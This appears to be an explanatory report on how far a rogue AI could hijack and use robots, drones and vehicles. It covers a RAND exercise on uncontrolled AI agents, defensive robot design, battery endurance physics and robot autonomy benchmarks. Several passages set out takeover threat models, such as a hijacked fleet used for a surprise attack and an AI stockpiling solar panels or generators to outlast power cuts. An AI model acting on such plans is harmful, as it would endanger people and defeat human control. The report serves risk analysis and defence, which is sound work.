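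AI could supply some of the expertise needed for an attack. In August 2026, American security agencies warned about attacks on industrial controllers in the energy, water and farming industries. They said AI-written programs had greatly reduced the expertise and time attackers needed, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*.

Robots may be easier to misuse than power stations. The manufacturer has already written software that turns a simple order, such as "walk forward", into the right joint movements, and a hijacker could use it without knowing any engineering. Coordinating thousands of robots to do something useful would be much harder.

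### What a seized fleet could do

An AI that seized existing robots and drones would get machines scattered across homes, warehouses and streets, partly charged and equipped for their normal jobs.

A hijacker who reaches the robots through a manufacturer's servers can lose them if the manufacturer shuts the servers down. The manufacturer may also be able to fix the flaw that let the hijacker in on its servers, as SharkNinja did, without customers having to install anything. Cutting off an AI that has spread across the internet would be much harder than cutting off the robots. 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI*, which summarizes another of Vermeer's papers, says that disconnecting large parts of the internet could be practically impossible because there are so many cables and alternative routes.

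A robot that ran its own AI model on board wouldn't need a connection, but the strongest models are too large to fit inside one. A model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, while the computers in current humanoids typically have between 16 and 128 gigabytes of memory. A server that can hold such a model may draw around 10 kilowatts, which would empty a 2,000 watt-hour robot battery in 12 minutes.

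A smaller model could run on board the robot and follow simple orders, such as driving to a place, but it would be worse at handling surprises. The hijacker could also plan everything in a data center and send instructions, but the robot would then need a connection. Vermeer and colleagues argue that robots without the hardware for a large AGI model would probably be less useful to an attacker who had such a model. Small models keep getting better, so this limit will probably weaken.

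The robots would also run out of power. Most drones and walking robots run for between several minutes and a few hours on a charge, and then they need a charger that someone else owns. A robot vacuum, for example, recharges at a dock in its owner's home. A hijacked fleet would be dangerous mainly until its batteries first ran out, unless it could keep the owners from taking back the chargers.

The weight a machine can carry limits the damage it can do. A typical delivery drone carries a few kilograms. Several of RAND's worst examples involve vehicles and drones loaded with explosives, but people working for the AI or robots with good hands would have to obtain the explosives and load them. An AI with that kind of help would already have capabilities well beyond hijacking existing machines.

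Unlike most existing robots and drones, cars and trucks are heavy and fast, can run for hours, and are already close to people. A coordinated hijacking of networked vehicles looks like the most dangerous thing an AI could do with existing machines. It could kill many people on the first day, but the vehicles can't refuel themselves, and defenders could block roads or disable the vehicles once they understood what was happening.

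The largest fleets tend to consist of the least capable machines. If somebody had hijacked 674,000 vacuum cleaners, the machines would have been spread across hundreds of thousands of homes, often behind closed doors, with owners who could pick them up or unplug them. But owners would only do this if they knew something was wrong. A hijacked vacuum that keeps cleaning gives them no reason for suspicion, so an AI could control a large fleet for months and then use it on a single day.

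These limits make a seized fleet a poor tool for ruling people. An AI that wanted lasting power would need machines that charge, repair and guard themselves, and today's robots can't do that without people. A seized fleet could be more useful in a surprise attack, particularly if the AI needs only a few hours of confusion to do something else. Most of the limits come from what companies have deployed so far. A humanoid with good hands could plug itself in, open doors and load a truck, so RAND's concern about the combination of abilities makes sense even though today's fleets are mostly harmless.

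### Would officials know what to do?

RAND has also tested how people in government might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, a role-playing exercise that RAND ran in 2025. The team ran the same scenario four times over two months, with a different group each time. Each game lasted two hours and had 10 to 16 players, who played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president.

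The exercise had two turns. In the first, the players discussed how to respond to a huge cyberattack that had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the country and left 26 people dead in Los Angeles. Intelligence reports described similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread worldwide and were taking over factories, and nobody knew what their goals were.

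The players' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to counter China's next step, for example around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they thought the US had to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. The US couldn't prepare to fight China and work closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess in the first week could have ruined the response.

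The players did agree on some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, including isolating data centers the attacker might have compromised, strengthening the defenses of vital infrastructure, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

All four groups doubted that the US could carry out the last of these. They wanted to switch off the riskiest machines and leave the rest running, but they didn't know which systems were vulnerable or how the government would stop them. The government would need help from the companies that make and run the machines, many of them abroad. Some players said off switches would have to be physically built into machines, since a hijacked robot might not respond to a stop command. Two groups discussed whether such switches would create security and civil rights problems.

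In two of the groups, some players wanted civilians to help, perhaps even by smashing machines that could be dangerous. Others worried that people would destroy equipment the country needed to recover.

An exercise like this shows how officials reason but not what an AI can do, because RAND's researchers decided that the attack would work, that 26 people would die and that the agents would take over factories. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government principals or staff, 11 of them in the fourth game. The rest were analysts. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario between games.

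Smith and colleagues list seven key issues that the players wanted to resolve, including who was responsible, what else the attacker might do and how the public would react. The list leaves out one of the most important physical questions, which is how long the seized machines could keep running without their owners. Knowing that most of the drones would be on the ground by evening might have calmed some of the players, though it wouldn't have helped with the water and power systems, which don't run on batteries.

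The exercise is still useful evidence about the time that physical limits might give people to respond. People can unplug a hijacked fleet only if they understand what is happening and agree on what to do, and these players weren't confident about either. Somani, Friedman and colleagues warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) that containment may not work if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They also found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

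### Making robots less useful to a hijacker

Besides trying to keep attackers out, designers can assume that one will eventually get in and build the robot so that the attacker gains little. This second approach is attractive when the attacker might be much better at hacking than the defenders.

Vermeer and colleagues borrow a principle from computer security called least functionality, which means giving a machine only the features its job requires. A robot that never picks anything up shouldn't have hands, and one that follows a fixed route doesn't need a powerful computer or extra sensors. They want regulators to require a reason for each added ability. This protection works even if an attacker takes complete control of the software, because hardware can't be added over the internet.

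They also suggest limiting a robot's speed, range of motion and turning force where its work allows. A gardening robot could move slowly, and one that lifts elderly people could have a weak grip. Someone who hijacks the software can remove a limit that exists only there, as the lawn mower in *Certifying Ghosts* shows, but can't make a small motor stronger. The drawback is that the owner can't either.

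Another proposal is that robots should accept software updates only by wire, while standing still at an authorized charging station, so that an attacker couldn't reprogram a whole fleet wirelessly while it is working. This would be an improvement for humanoids, since *SoK* (2025), a survey of their security, found that most have weak update systems that don't check whether new software comes from the manufacturer.

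Wired updates wouldn't solve the whole problem. The charging stations have to get the updates from somewhere, so a hijacker could attack the stations or the manufacturer instead. Fixes might also reach some robots more slowly, and slow fixes are already a problem. In May 2026, Universal Robots, which makes robot arms for factories, fixed a flaw rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* pointed out that the fix does nothing until somebody installs it. There was no known attack using the flaw, and company firewalls normally keep the arms off the open internet. Vermeer and colleagues think charging stations would reduce delays in installing fixes, because every robot would get regular updates when it charged.

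The last defense is an off switch. Vermeer and colleagues propose that robots should have wireless receivers for a safe-shutdown signal and for signals that warn them away from places like oil refineries. A robot that malfunctions would first avoid people, then avoid vital infrastructure, and finally go somewhere safe to wait for repair. This is sensible for an ordinary fault but less reassuring against a hijacker, because the robot's own software has to obey the signal, and every extra receiver is another possible way in. The flaws in the robot dog also gave an attacker access to its emergency stop command.

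A physical switch that cuts the power would avoid this problem, but a person has to reach it. That's easy with a vacuum cleaner, risky with a strong humanoid that resists, and impossible with a drone in flight. Cutting the power to a drone over a crowd would also drop it on the people below. Vermeer and colleagues say that drones would need safe places to land or, failing that, safe places to crash.

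One advantage of these measures over trying to make AI trustworthy is that they work whoever is in control. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument for defenses in general. If people could stop a superintelligence that tried to do harm, they would also be protected from a criminal, a hostile state or an AI company using an obedient one.

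### Cost and enforcement

Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that few if any of the broad restrictions they propose on robot abilities would come without a serious economic cost. Removing a robot's hands to make it safer, for example, would also remove most of the reasons to buy it. Such restrictions suit vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers, but they work badly for humanoids, whose main appeal is that one machine can do many jobs.

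Vermeer and colleagues also doubt that governments could enforce bans. Countries and companies would have to agree that a ban was necessary, and many would expect the benefits of the robots to outweigh the risks. Criminals and hostile states could build robots that ignored the rules, and law-abiding companies could follow the wording of a rule while avoiding its purpose. Inspectors would have to check enormous numbers of machines. They therefore recommend strict bans only for the worst combinations, such as weaponized general-purpose robots with AGI in civilian hands, and lighter rules for the rest.

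From January 20, 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will require that the control systems of robots and other machines not create a hazard even when someone maliciously interferes with them, according to HeadTopics' *ロボットの認識・動作に及ぶサイバーリスク、VicOneが実機を用いた攻撃デモで可視化*. Manufacturers could comply with either better software or weaker motors, and many will probably choose software because it costs less and lets them keep the features they sell.

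Vermeer and colleagues argue for acting now, while the robot industry is young and manufacturers can still change their designs cheaply. Adding a physical switch to next year's model is much easier than adding one to a million robots that people have already bought.

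## How long can robots and drones run before they need energy?

A small hovering drone usually has to land within about half an hour, and a humanoid robot usually stops within a few hours. Dividing stored energy by power draw, as in the earlier robot example, slightly overstates endurance. Draining a lithium-ion battery completely damages it, so operators commonly hold back about a fifth of the charge. The robot in that example, with a 10-kilogram battery at 200 watt-hours per kilogram (Wh/kg), would run for a little over three hours instead of four.

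### How much energy a kilogram holds

The cells in a typical electric car store 250 to 300 Wh/kg, according to a battery executive quoted in IEEE Spectrum. A finished battery stores less per kilogram because its casing, wiring and cooling add weight. According to CarNewsChina's *CATL unveils 3rd-gen Qilin with 3,000kW output and condensed matter battery* (2026), the cells in a new CATL car battery store 280 Wh/kg, but the complete 125-kilowatt-hour pack weighs 625 kilograms, which works out at 200 Wh/kg. Cheaper iron-phosphate batteries store even less. SMM's *Battery Tech Peak Clash and Solid-State Progress* (2026) puts the latest one from the Chinese carmaker BYD at 162 Wh/kg.

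Gasoline holds about 12,000 Wh/kg as heat, but engines waste most of it. *Towards Long-endurance Flight* (2017) describes a four-rotor drone with a small gasoline engine that burns 554 grams of fuel per kilowatt-hour of work. That is about 1,800 useful Wh/kg, nine times as much as the car pack. A good truck diesel burns closer to 200 grams per kilowatt-hour, which gives about 5,000 Wh/kg, or 25 times as much as the pack. These figures slightly overstate fuel's advantage, since an engine is much heavier than an electric motor of the same power. The extra weight hardly matters on a long trip, and the fuel tank gets lighter along the way, while a battery does not get lighter as it drains.

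### Why hovering is so expensive

A drone hovers by throwing air downward. Suppose the air passes through the rotors at speed v. The rotors then move ρAv kilograms of air every second, where ρ is the density of the air and A is the total area that the rotors sweep. Farther down, the air reaches twice that speed, so the upward push is 2ρAv². In a hover the push equals the drone's weight, mg, which gives v = √(mg / 2ρA). The ideal power is the weight times v:

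P = (mg)^1.5 / √(2ρA)

P is in watts, m is the drone's mass in kilograms, g is the strength of gravity (9.81 meters per second squared), ρ is about 1.225 kilograms per cubic meter at sea level, and A is in square meters. No rotor reaches this ideal. *Range, Endurance, and Optimal Speed Estimates for Multicopters* (2021) gives typical propeller efficiencies of 50% to 70%, and the motors and electronics lose some more power.

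A 2-kilogram drone with four rotors that together sweep 0.2 square meters would need 124 watts to hover with ideal rotors. If only half of the battery's power goes into useful lift, the battery has to supply 248 watts. A 0.6-kilogram battery at 200 Wh/kg stores 120 watt-hours, of which 96 are usable, so the drone can hover for about 23 minutes.

A second battery doubles the drone's energy but makes it 30% heavier, at 2.6 kilograms. Because power grows with mass to the power of 1.5, the drone needs 48% more power and flies for 31 minutes, rather than the 46 it would manage if power stayed the same. A third battery extends the flight to 34 minutes. *Flying batteries* (Jain and Mueller, 2019) shows that hover time peaks when the battery makes up two thirds of the total mass, whatever the battery or propellers. For this drone, the peak is just under 36 minutes, with 2.8 kilograms of battery.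 The achievable peak would be lower, because a drone carrying that much battery would need a stronger frame and bigger motors, which add mass.

The formula agrees well with real machines. DJI, a Chinese company, says its Matrice 400, a large four-rotor drone, hovers for up to 53 minutes in still air. The drone has 25-inch propellers and weighs 10.67 kilograms with a camera. Manuals.plus' *DJI Matrice 400 Enterprise Drone* lists a 977 watt-hour battery that weighs 4.72 kilograms, or 207 Wh/kg. If DJI measured the hover at 10.67 kilograms, the ideal power is about 610 watts and the battery supplied about 1,100, so the drone is roughly 55% efficient. DJI drained the battery completely to get its figure, which a careful owner wouldn't do. The battery already makes up 44% of the weight, so a larger one would add little flight time.

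Larger batteries give diminishing returns in flight time. *COMET* (2025) reports that a smaller experimental drone hovered for 24.3 minutes at 1.25 kilograms, and for 35.5 minutes with a larger battery. The published efficiencies imply that the larger battery held about 80% more energy, but hover time rose by only 46%.

Cargo adds weight as a heavier battery does, but it supplies no energy, so it shortens flights. With a 1-kilogram load, the 2-kilogram drone would hover for less than 13 minutes. In the hijacking scenarios, an AI would use the drones to carry something, so they would fly for less time than advertised, because advertised flight times are for drones that carry little or nothing.

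### Wings and fuel

An airplane wing supports weight by pushing a lot of air gently downward, like a rotor with a very large area. A small airplane might have a lift-to-drag ratio of 10, so it needs a forward push of only a tenth of its weight. At 15 meters per second, a 2-kilogram airplane then needs about 29 watts of ideal power, or 59 watts from the battery at 50% efficiency. The battery that kept the four-rotor drone up for 23 minutes would keep this airplane up for more than an hour and a half, long enough to cover almost 90 kilometers. However, the airplane can't stop in midair, and it needs room to take off and land. Some drones use rotors for takeoff and wings for the trip, but carrying both adds weight.

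Fuel makes an even bigger difference. The gasoline drone in *Towards Long-endurance Flight* weighs 6.5 kilograms empty, can take off at 10 kilograms, and needs about 1 kilowatt to hover at that weight. With 3.5 kilograms of gasoline it could stay up for more than six hours, or more than eight counting the weight it loses as it burns fuel. A battery weighing 3.5 kilograms would power it for about 40 minutes. These times are calculated, and a real flight would leave some fuel in the tank, but the gap is roughly tenfold, so gasoline would still last much longer under far more pessimistic assumptions.

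Short flight times offer protection against the drones most people have seen, but not against all drones. Military drones with wings and engines already fly for a day or more, though they are bigger, louder and more expensive, there are far fewer of them, and someone has to bring them fuel.

### Walking and rolling

Ground machines don't have to hold themselves up with moving air, so engineers compare them by cost of transport, which is the energy a machine uses divided by its weight and by the distance it covers. It has no units, and lower is better. A cost of transport of 1 means moving the machine one meter along the ground takes as much energy as lifting it one meter.

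*X2-N* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the battery power used by a 30.7-kilogram humanoid whose feet turn into wheels, which allows an unusually fair comparison of walking and rolling. Commanded to move at 1 meter per second, the robot drew 173 watts on foot, with a cost of transport (energy used per unit of weight and distance) of 1.65. On wheels it drew 111 to 123 watts, with a cost of transport of 0.32 to 0.35. Part of this fivefold gap arises because the robot walked slower than commanded, at about a third of a meter per second, as the energy figures imply. Had it walked at the full speed on the same power, its cost of transport would have been about 0.57, still well above the figure for wheels.

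| Machine | Battery power | Cost of transport | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid on foot, told to go 1 m/s | 173 W | 1.65 | Ning and colleagues |
| Same humanoid on wheels | 111–123 W | 0.32–0.35 | Ning and colleagues |
| Large four-rotor drone at 10 m/s | about 990 W | about 0.95 | calculated from DJI |
| Small airplane at 15 m/s (hypothetical) | 59 W | 0.2 | calculated above |
| Two-ton electric car | depends on speed | about 0.02 | calculated from CarNewsChina |

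The car figure assumes that a two-ton car travels 1,000 kilometers on its 125-kilowatt-hour pack, which is the maker's advertised range and more than most drivers would get. Even if the car used twice as much energy, it would easily beat every other machine in the table. Unlike legs, wheels don't lift the body or hit the ground hard with every step. The drone used less energy per meter than the walking humanoid because it moves so much faster, but it can't stop to rest in the air.

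Robots also use energy while standing still. Ning and colleagues' humanoid drew 74 watts while idle to run its computer, radios and motor electronics, about two thirds of what it drew when rolling. *Stay Seated* (Yanagida, Miyazawa and Horii, 2026) measured 111 watts for a standing Unitree G1, the humanoid with the security flaws described earlier. Its 421 watt-hour battery would last 3.8 hours at that rate. The researchers also trained the robot to move around on an office chair, but sitting reduced its power draw by only 10 watts, which would add about 22 minutes. They ran a single one-minute trial in each posture, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

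Walking takes more power. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, tested four walking controllers on a G1. The cost of transport (energy used per unit of weight and distance) for walking forward ranged from 0.44 to 0.58, counting only the work at the joints. For a robot of about 35 kilograms walking at 1 meter per second, the lowest figure works out to roughly 150 watts at the joints. In Ning and colleagues' robot, about half of the battery's power reached the joints at that commanded speed. If the same is true of the G1, it would draw nearly 300 watts and walk for about an hour and a half.

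Choi and colleagues tested different controllers on the same robot, and the best used a quarter less energy at the joints than the worst, though each figure comes from only two to six runs. They trained some of the controllers in a simulation where gravity at first pulled slightly forward, as if the robot were always walking downhill, and removed this help before training ended. The best controller combined this method with recordings of people walking. An AI could make this kind of improvement without touching any hardware, since almost all of the work happens in simulation.

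### What humanoids manage in 2026

The American company Agility Robotics makes Digit, a humanoid robot for warehouses. In March 2025 the company advertised a battery for Digit that lasts up to four hours. In October 2026 it said the next model, Digit 5, will run for only 90 minutes but charge in nine minutes. Early customers should get Digit 5 in the first half of 2027.

Agility's Digit 5 runs for less time per charge than the previous model, but it would be more useful in a warehouse because it spends less of its time charging. It is meant to work for 90 minutes and then charge for 9, so it would work 91% of the time, or nearly 22 hours a day. The previous model worked two minutes for every minute of charging, which allows 16 hours a day. Agility promises "more than 20 hours", which leaves some time for walking to the charger. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5, il robot umanoide lavora 90 minuti con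 9 di ricarica* points out that these are targets and that nobody has published measurements.

The robot can never go far from a charger. At 1 meter per second, a Digit 5 can go at most 2.7 kilometers out and still get back, and less if it does any work when it gets there. Cassie, an earlier legged robot from the same company, gives a rough idea of how far a one-way trip could go. It ran 5 kilometers on one charge in 53 minutes, including about six and a half minutes of troubleshooting, according to the World Economic Forum's *Cassie the bipedal robot runs a 5k* (2021). Cassie was little more than a pair of legs, with no arms to power and nothing to carry.

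The charger also has to be powerful, because filling the battery ten times as fast as the robot empties it takes at least ten times the power the robot draws. If a working Digit draws 500 watts, which is a guess, its charger needs at least 5 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. One charger could in principle serve 11 robots in strict rotation. Whoever controls a few dozen such chargers could therefore stop the hundreds of robots that depend on them within 90 minutes by shutting the chargers off.

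Frequent charging also wears out the battery. A robot on this schedule charges 14 or 15 times a day, or more than 5,000 times a year. The DJI drone battery is rated for 400 charges, and a battery with that life would last Digit 5 four weeks. Nyobolt, the British company that supplies the new battery, promises exceptional life, but TecnoAndroid notes that neither the number of cycles nor the battery's capacity is public. Nyobolt is also Agility's only supplier for the battery, and Agility lists possible trouble with the supplier among its business risks.

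*The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* lists energy inefficiency and limited battery life among the major barriers to everyday use of humanoid robots in homes. These barriers are already much lower in a warehouse with chargers every few dozen meters. A rogue AI that had such a warehouse and cooperative staff would have the same advantage. Without the staff, it would need robots that can keep the chargers working, which depends more on the robots' skill than on energy.

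### Swapped batteries, cables and sunlight

A machine can run longer than one battery lasts if it keeps getting charged replacements. Jain and Mueller had small drones carry charged batteries up to a larger drone in flight. Each small drone landed on top of the larger one, powered it until the battery was empty, and flew off to make room for the next. The larger drone normally hovered for 12 minutes, but with these swaps it stayed up for 57. Sometimes a small drone landed without making electrical contact, and a person on the ground had to change the empty batteries by hand.

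Swapping moves the problem to the ground without removing it. Keeping one Matrice 400 in the air around the clock would take about 27 full batteries a day. At 400 charges each, the drone would wear out a 4.7-kilogram battery about every two weeks. One drone could live with that easily, but 10,000 of them would need some 250,000 new batteries a year, and a self-sufficient AI would have to make them. (The war in Ukraine, which comes later, shows what supplying batteries to a front line involves.)

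According to the Stanford review, a base station can power a robot indefinitely through a cable. DJI sells a battery for its large drone that works with a tether, and most industrial robot arms run on mains power. The energy limits in this section therefore matter little for a robot factory and mostly affect machines that have to leave the building, such as those that would attack people, chase survivors, or guard a power line.

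Solar power can keep some winged aircraft flying for weeks, but it supplies too little energy to keep a small four-rotor drone in the air or a humanoid robot walking for long. Bright noon sun delivers about 1,000 watts per square meter, and a good panel turns about 22% of it into electricity. A 2-kilogram four-rotor drone with 0.2 square meters of panels would collect 44 watts but need 248 to fly. A humanoid with half a square meter of panels on its back would collect 110 watts at noon, roughly enough for a G1 to stand still. In a sunny place, it would average around 22 watts over day and night, so it would have to stay switched off for most of a day to collect enough energy for an hour and a half of walking. Winged aircraft need much less power for their size. The solar-powered Zephyr stayed in the air for 64 days in 2022, although it is a huge, fragile airplane with a tiny payload.

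If 100 humanoids drew 500 watts each around the clock, about 1,100 square meters of solar panels on the ground, less than a fifth of a football field, could supply them with the help of batteries. A diesel generator with 1,000 liters of fuel would run the same robots for two or three days. Cutting the mains would therefore stop robots in a seized warehouse within hours if the AI had made no preparations, but might achieve very little if it had. It would also leave the neighbors without power. People who think energy limits would protect us tend to imagine an unprepared AI, while those who think the limits would only cause a delay tend to imagine one that has had a year to buy solar panels.

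### The robot's own computer

As noted earlier, a server big enough for the strongest AI models would drain a robot's battery in minutes. Smaller computers still use a noticeable share of it. Agility Robotics' *The Latest From Agility* describes the Digit robot's computing needs as growing along with its abilities, and links this to Jetson Thor, NVIDIA's computer for robots, which can draw up to about 130 watts. That much extra power would cut a standing G1's endurance from 3.8 hours to about 1.7, and the 2-kilogram drone's from 23 minutes to 15, before counting the computer's weight. It would add only about 1% to the 12 kilowatts an electric car uses on the highway.

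The more computing a walking or flying robot does on board, the sooner its battery runs out. Running the AI in a data center avoids this tradeoff, but defenders can jam the radio link. (The section on human labor covers what data centers need.) The limit on onboard computing should weaken faster than any other discussed here, because chip efficiency has been improving much faster than batteries.

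### What a cleverer AI could change

A drone hovers by pushing air downward, which takes a minimum amount of power. That minimum is about 55% of what the Matrice 400 uses, so perfect propellers and motors would less than double its flight time. Larger rotors lower the minimum, but halving it takes four times the rotor area, and a drone with rotors that big would not fit through a door.

Physics sets no comparable minimum for walking on level ground. Simple two-legged machines have walked down gentle slopes with no motors, powered only by gravity. On a slope of 3%, such a machine has a cost of transport of 0.03. A walking person's is about 0.3, counting all the food energy the body burns. People get much of their push from the ankle, where tendons store and return energy like springs. In Choi and colleagues' simulations, the robot's ankles did at most about 11% of the positive work, compared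 with 40 to 50% in people. Standing still should take almost no energy, and a robot that could lock its joints and put its computer to sleep would come close to that. So a lot of the drain on a humanoid's battery today is due to its design, and an AI that was very good at engineering could fix much of it.

Each battery material has a chemical limit on how much energy it can store, but engineers can try many materials. IEEE Spectrum explains that silicon can hold ten times as much lithium as the graphite in most batteries. But the silicon cell it reported on stored slightly less than twice as much energy for its weight as a car cell, because the rest of the cell weighs as much as before. Silicon also swells as it absorbs lithium, and engineers have to keep it from breaking the cell apart.

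The energy density of lithium-ion batteries has grown slowly. The first commercial cells, which Sony sold in 1991, stored about 80 Wh/kg, and a good car cell in 2026 stores about 280. That is less than 4% growth a year, or a doubling about every 20 years. The best cells have improved faster. In April 2026 CATL announced a 350 Wh/kg car cell and called it a record for mass-produced batteries. The American company Amprius (2025) was already bringing a 450 Wh/kg cell toward volume production, and *Amprius Batteries Boost Energy for Long-endurance Drones* (Weitering, 2026) reported that the company's newest cells reach 500. Among cheaper batteries, BYD's latest iron-phosphate model improved by only 5% over the previous generation, but it charges to 97% in nine minutes.

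A better battery can take years to get from the laboratory to the market. An independent laboratory verified a 500 Wh/kg cell from Amprius well before 2026. According to DroneLife, the company's earlier cells of this kind needed special processes and never reached commercial volumes, but its new cell is supposed to be made on ordinary production lines, with sales due to begin in the last quarter of 2026. An AI might shorten the search for a design, but it would still have to charge and drain test cells hundreds of times to see how they age, and then get a factory to make them.

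If the new cells arrive on time and lose as much energy density to packaging as CATL's car cells do, a finished pack would store about 360 Wh/kg. The 2-kilogram drone would then hover for about 41 minutes instead of 23, but it would still spend most of its day on a charger.

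## How well do robots work without people guiding and repairing them?

Robots now work reliably alone on jobs that people have prepared in detail, but they fail at most ordinary jobs in unfamiliar places. General-purpose AI models got much better at controlling robots during 2026, and in some of the newest results they beat models that companies had trained specially to do it. People still do nearly all the repairs.

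### How a robot decides what to do next

A traditional factory arm repeats movements that an engineer programmed, so every part has to arrive in exactly the right place. Newer robots use a trained model to choose their movements. The most common kind, a vision-language-action model, uses camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" to generate the next few movements. The robot carries them out, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats until the robot finishes or runs out of time.

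These models learn mainly from demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task by teleoperation, or moves its arms by hand, while the robot records camera images and joint positions. Developers can also have a virtual robot practice in simulation, where falls do no damage. In reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, the software tries movements, gets a score for each attempt and gradually shifts toward movements that score well.

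Companies often combine two models to control a robot. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a language model plans the job and a vision-language-action model moves the joints. The planner is usually small so it can answer quickly. For example, the humanoid maker Figure used one with 7 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of the strongest models.

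### Why robots have so little to learn from

Language models learned from text that people had already written. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, a large one trains on up to 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), while the largest collections of robot data hold about a million episodes, each a record of one attempt at one task. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would need more than 80,000 years to read 15 trillion tokens.

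Collections of robot training data are growing. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model that learned from more than 100,000 hours (about 11 years) of real robot movement. It completed 57.4% of tasks in RoboCasa365, a set of simulated household jobs, beating the previous best by 10.8 percentage points. An hour of robot video contains far more raw data than an hour of reading, so hours of robot data and hours of reading aren't strictly comparable. But each new hour of robot data costs money, because it usually takes a robot, a room and a person to steer.

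Simulation costs less than testing on a real robot, but it can omit real-world limits. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), an AI system wrote programs for a real robot to plug in a charger. When it refined its program only in simulation, the program failed all 30 real trials because the robot couldn't grasp the plug. The simulated depth camera could see objects at closer range than the real one could. When the AI could switch freely between simulation, real trials and human demonstrations, the program succeeded every time. Each result comes from a single attempt at writing the program, so another attempt using only simulation might not have failed every trial. Still, even an AI with enormous computing power would need good measurements of the real robot and its surroundings to rely on practice in simulation.

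### What happens in unfamiliar places

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent test. In September and October 2026, evaluators took robots to 124 sites, including homes, food courts, parks and factories, and made up tasks using whatever was there. They compared five vision-language-action models with three general-purpose models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. No system completed more than 13% of its tasks in any category, such as stacking or opening things. The success rate was about 31% on tasks the evaluators considered easy and 0.4% on the hardest.

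The specialized models did much better after training on 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded on the same robot at the same site. The best one then averaged 84% on a single research arm and 94% on a two-armed robot. Even so, one model opened a drawer in all 25 trials but never put a marker in a holder with the same arm. On a humanoid, no model completed any of the five tasks.

Robots can lose much of their trained skill when their surroundings change slightly. *World Pilot* (2026) compared models on folding towels, closing containers and similar jobs, and found that the performance of three rival models fell by 25 to 50 percentage points when the objects or their positions changed. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that moving the camera tends to do more harm than changing the lighting or background.

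How much robots' unreliability protects people depends on what an AI would use them for. A 13% success rate would be useless to a warehouse or a self-sufficient AI, but it might be enough for a surprise attack with a large hijacked fleet.

### Language models at the controls

General-purpose models can also run robots without a specialized model in between, but as of October 2025 they did it poorly. Sharrock and colleagues, at the AI testing company Andon Labs, had language models steer a small wheeled robot around an office to deliver butter. The robot had no arms, so the test measured planning and common sense. People who steered it remotely with the same tools scored 95% on average, while the best model scored 40%. No model ever noticed that the person it was looking for had moved. One robot went closer to some stairs to photograph them and drove off the edge.

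In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight staff members who weren't robotics experts formed two teams, one with access to Claude, and tried to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Ten months after the experiment, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026, *Project Fetch*) gave a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, most of the same tasks with almost no human help. It took under 10 minutes to finish the four tasks that both teams had completed. Those tasks had taken the team with Claude 181 minutes and the other team 361.

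Those four tasks consisted largely of software work, such as connecting to the dog's sensors and writing a program to steer it. The model still couldn't get the ball back. It moved the dog behind the ball but pushed too clumsily, while people holding a controller learned to nudge the ball home after some practice. (Neither human team managed to write a program that did it either.)

Balancing is harder still for a language model because it reacts so slowly. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, estimate that keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 corrections a second, while the models they tested could manage one every few seconds. Even when they paused the simulation between commands to give the models time to respond, no model could get a fallen humanoid to stand up. With direct control of a simulated arm, the best model completed 5.5% of its tasks. Models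 did better when they gave commands to a separate program that handled walking, which most commercial robot dogs have.

Progress since then has been fast. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for two robot arms. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 trials, a higher rate than any of the 40 specialized models on the public leaderboard, while the older GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9%. But Astra never inserted tubes into a rack successfully, which the best specialized model did 59% of the time. On real arms, some of Astra's movements damaged the equipment.

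In October, *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general-purpose models on six jobs with a real two-armed robot. Each model could make at most 40 moves per trial. The best model averaged 48%, counting partial progress, but rarely finished a job. A typical serious mistake was knocking something off the table and out of the arms' reach. One model squeezed the cap of a pen so that it shot away.

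The strongest result came a month later from Apple. Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, connected Opus 5.5 to a real robot arm and had it try 12 tasks nine times each, with no demonstrations. It succeeded in 104 of 108 trials, while two leading specialized models succeeded in 49 and 30. When a bottle was out of reach, it used a wooden spoon to tip the bottle toward itself. The comparison somewhat favored Opus 5.5, because it could clear an error after a collision and continue, while a collision that interrupted another model's motion ended the trial. Without that advantage, it still succeeded in 94 trials.

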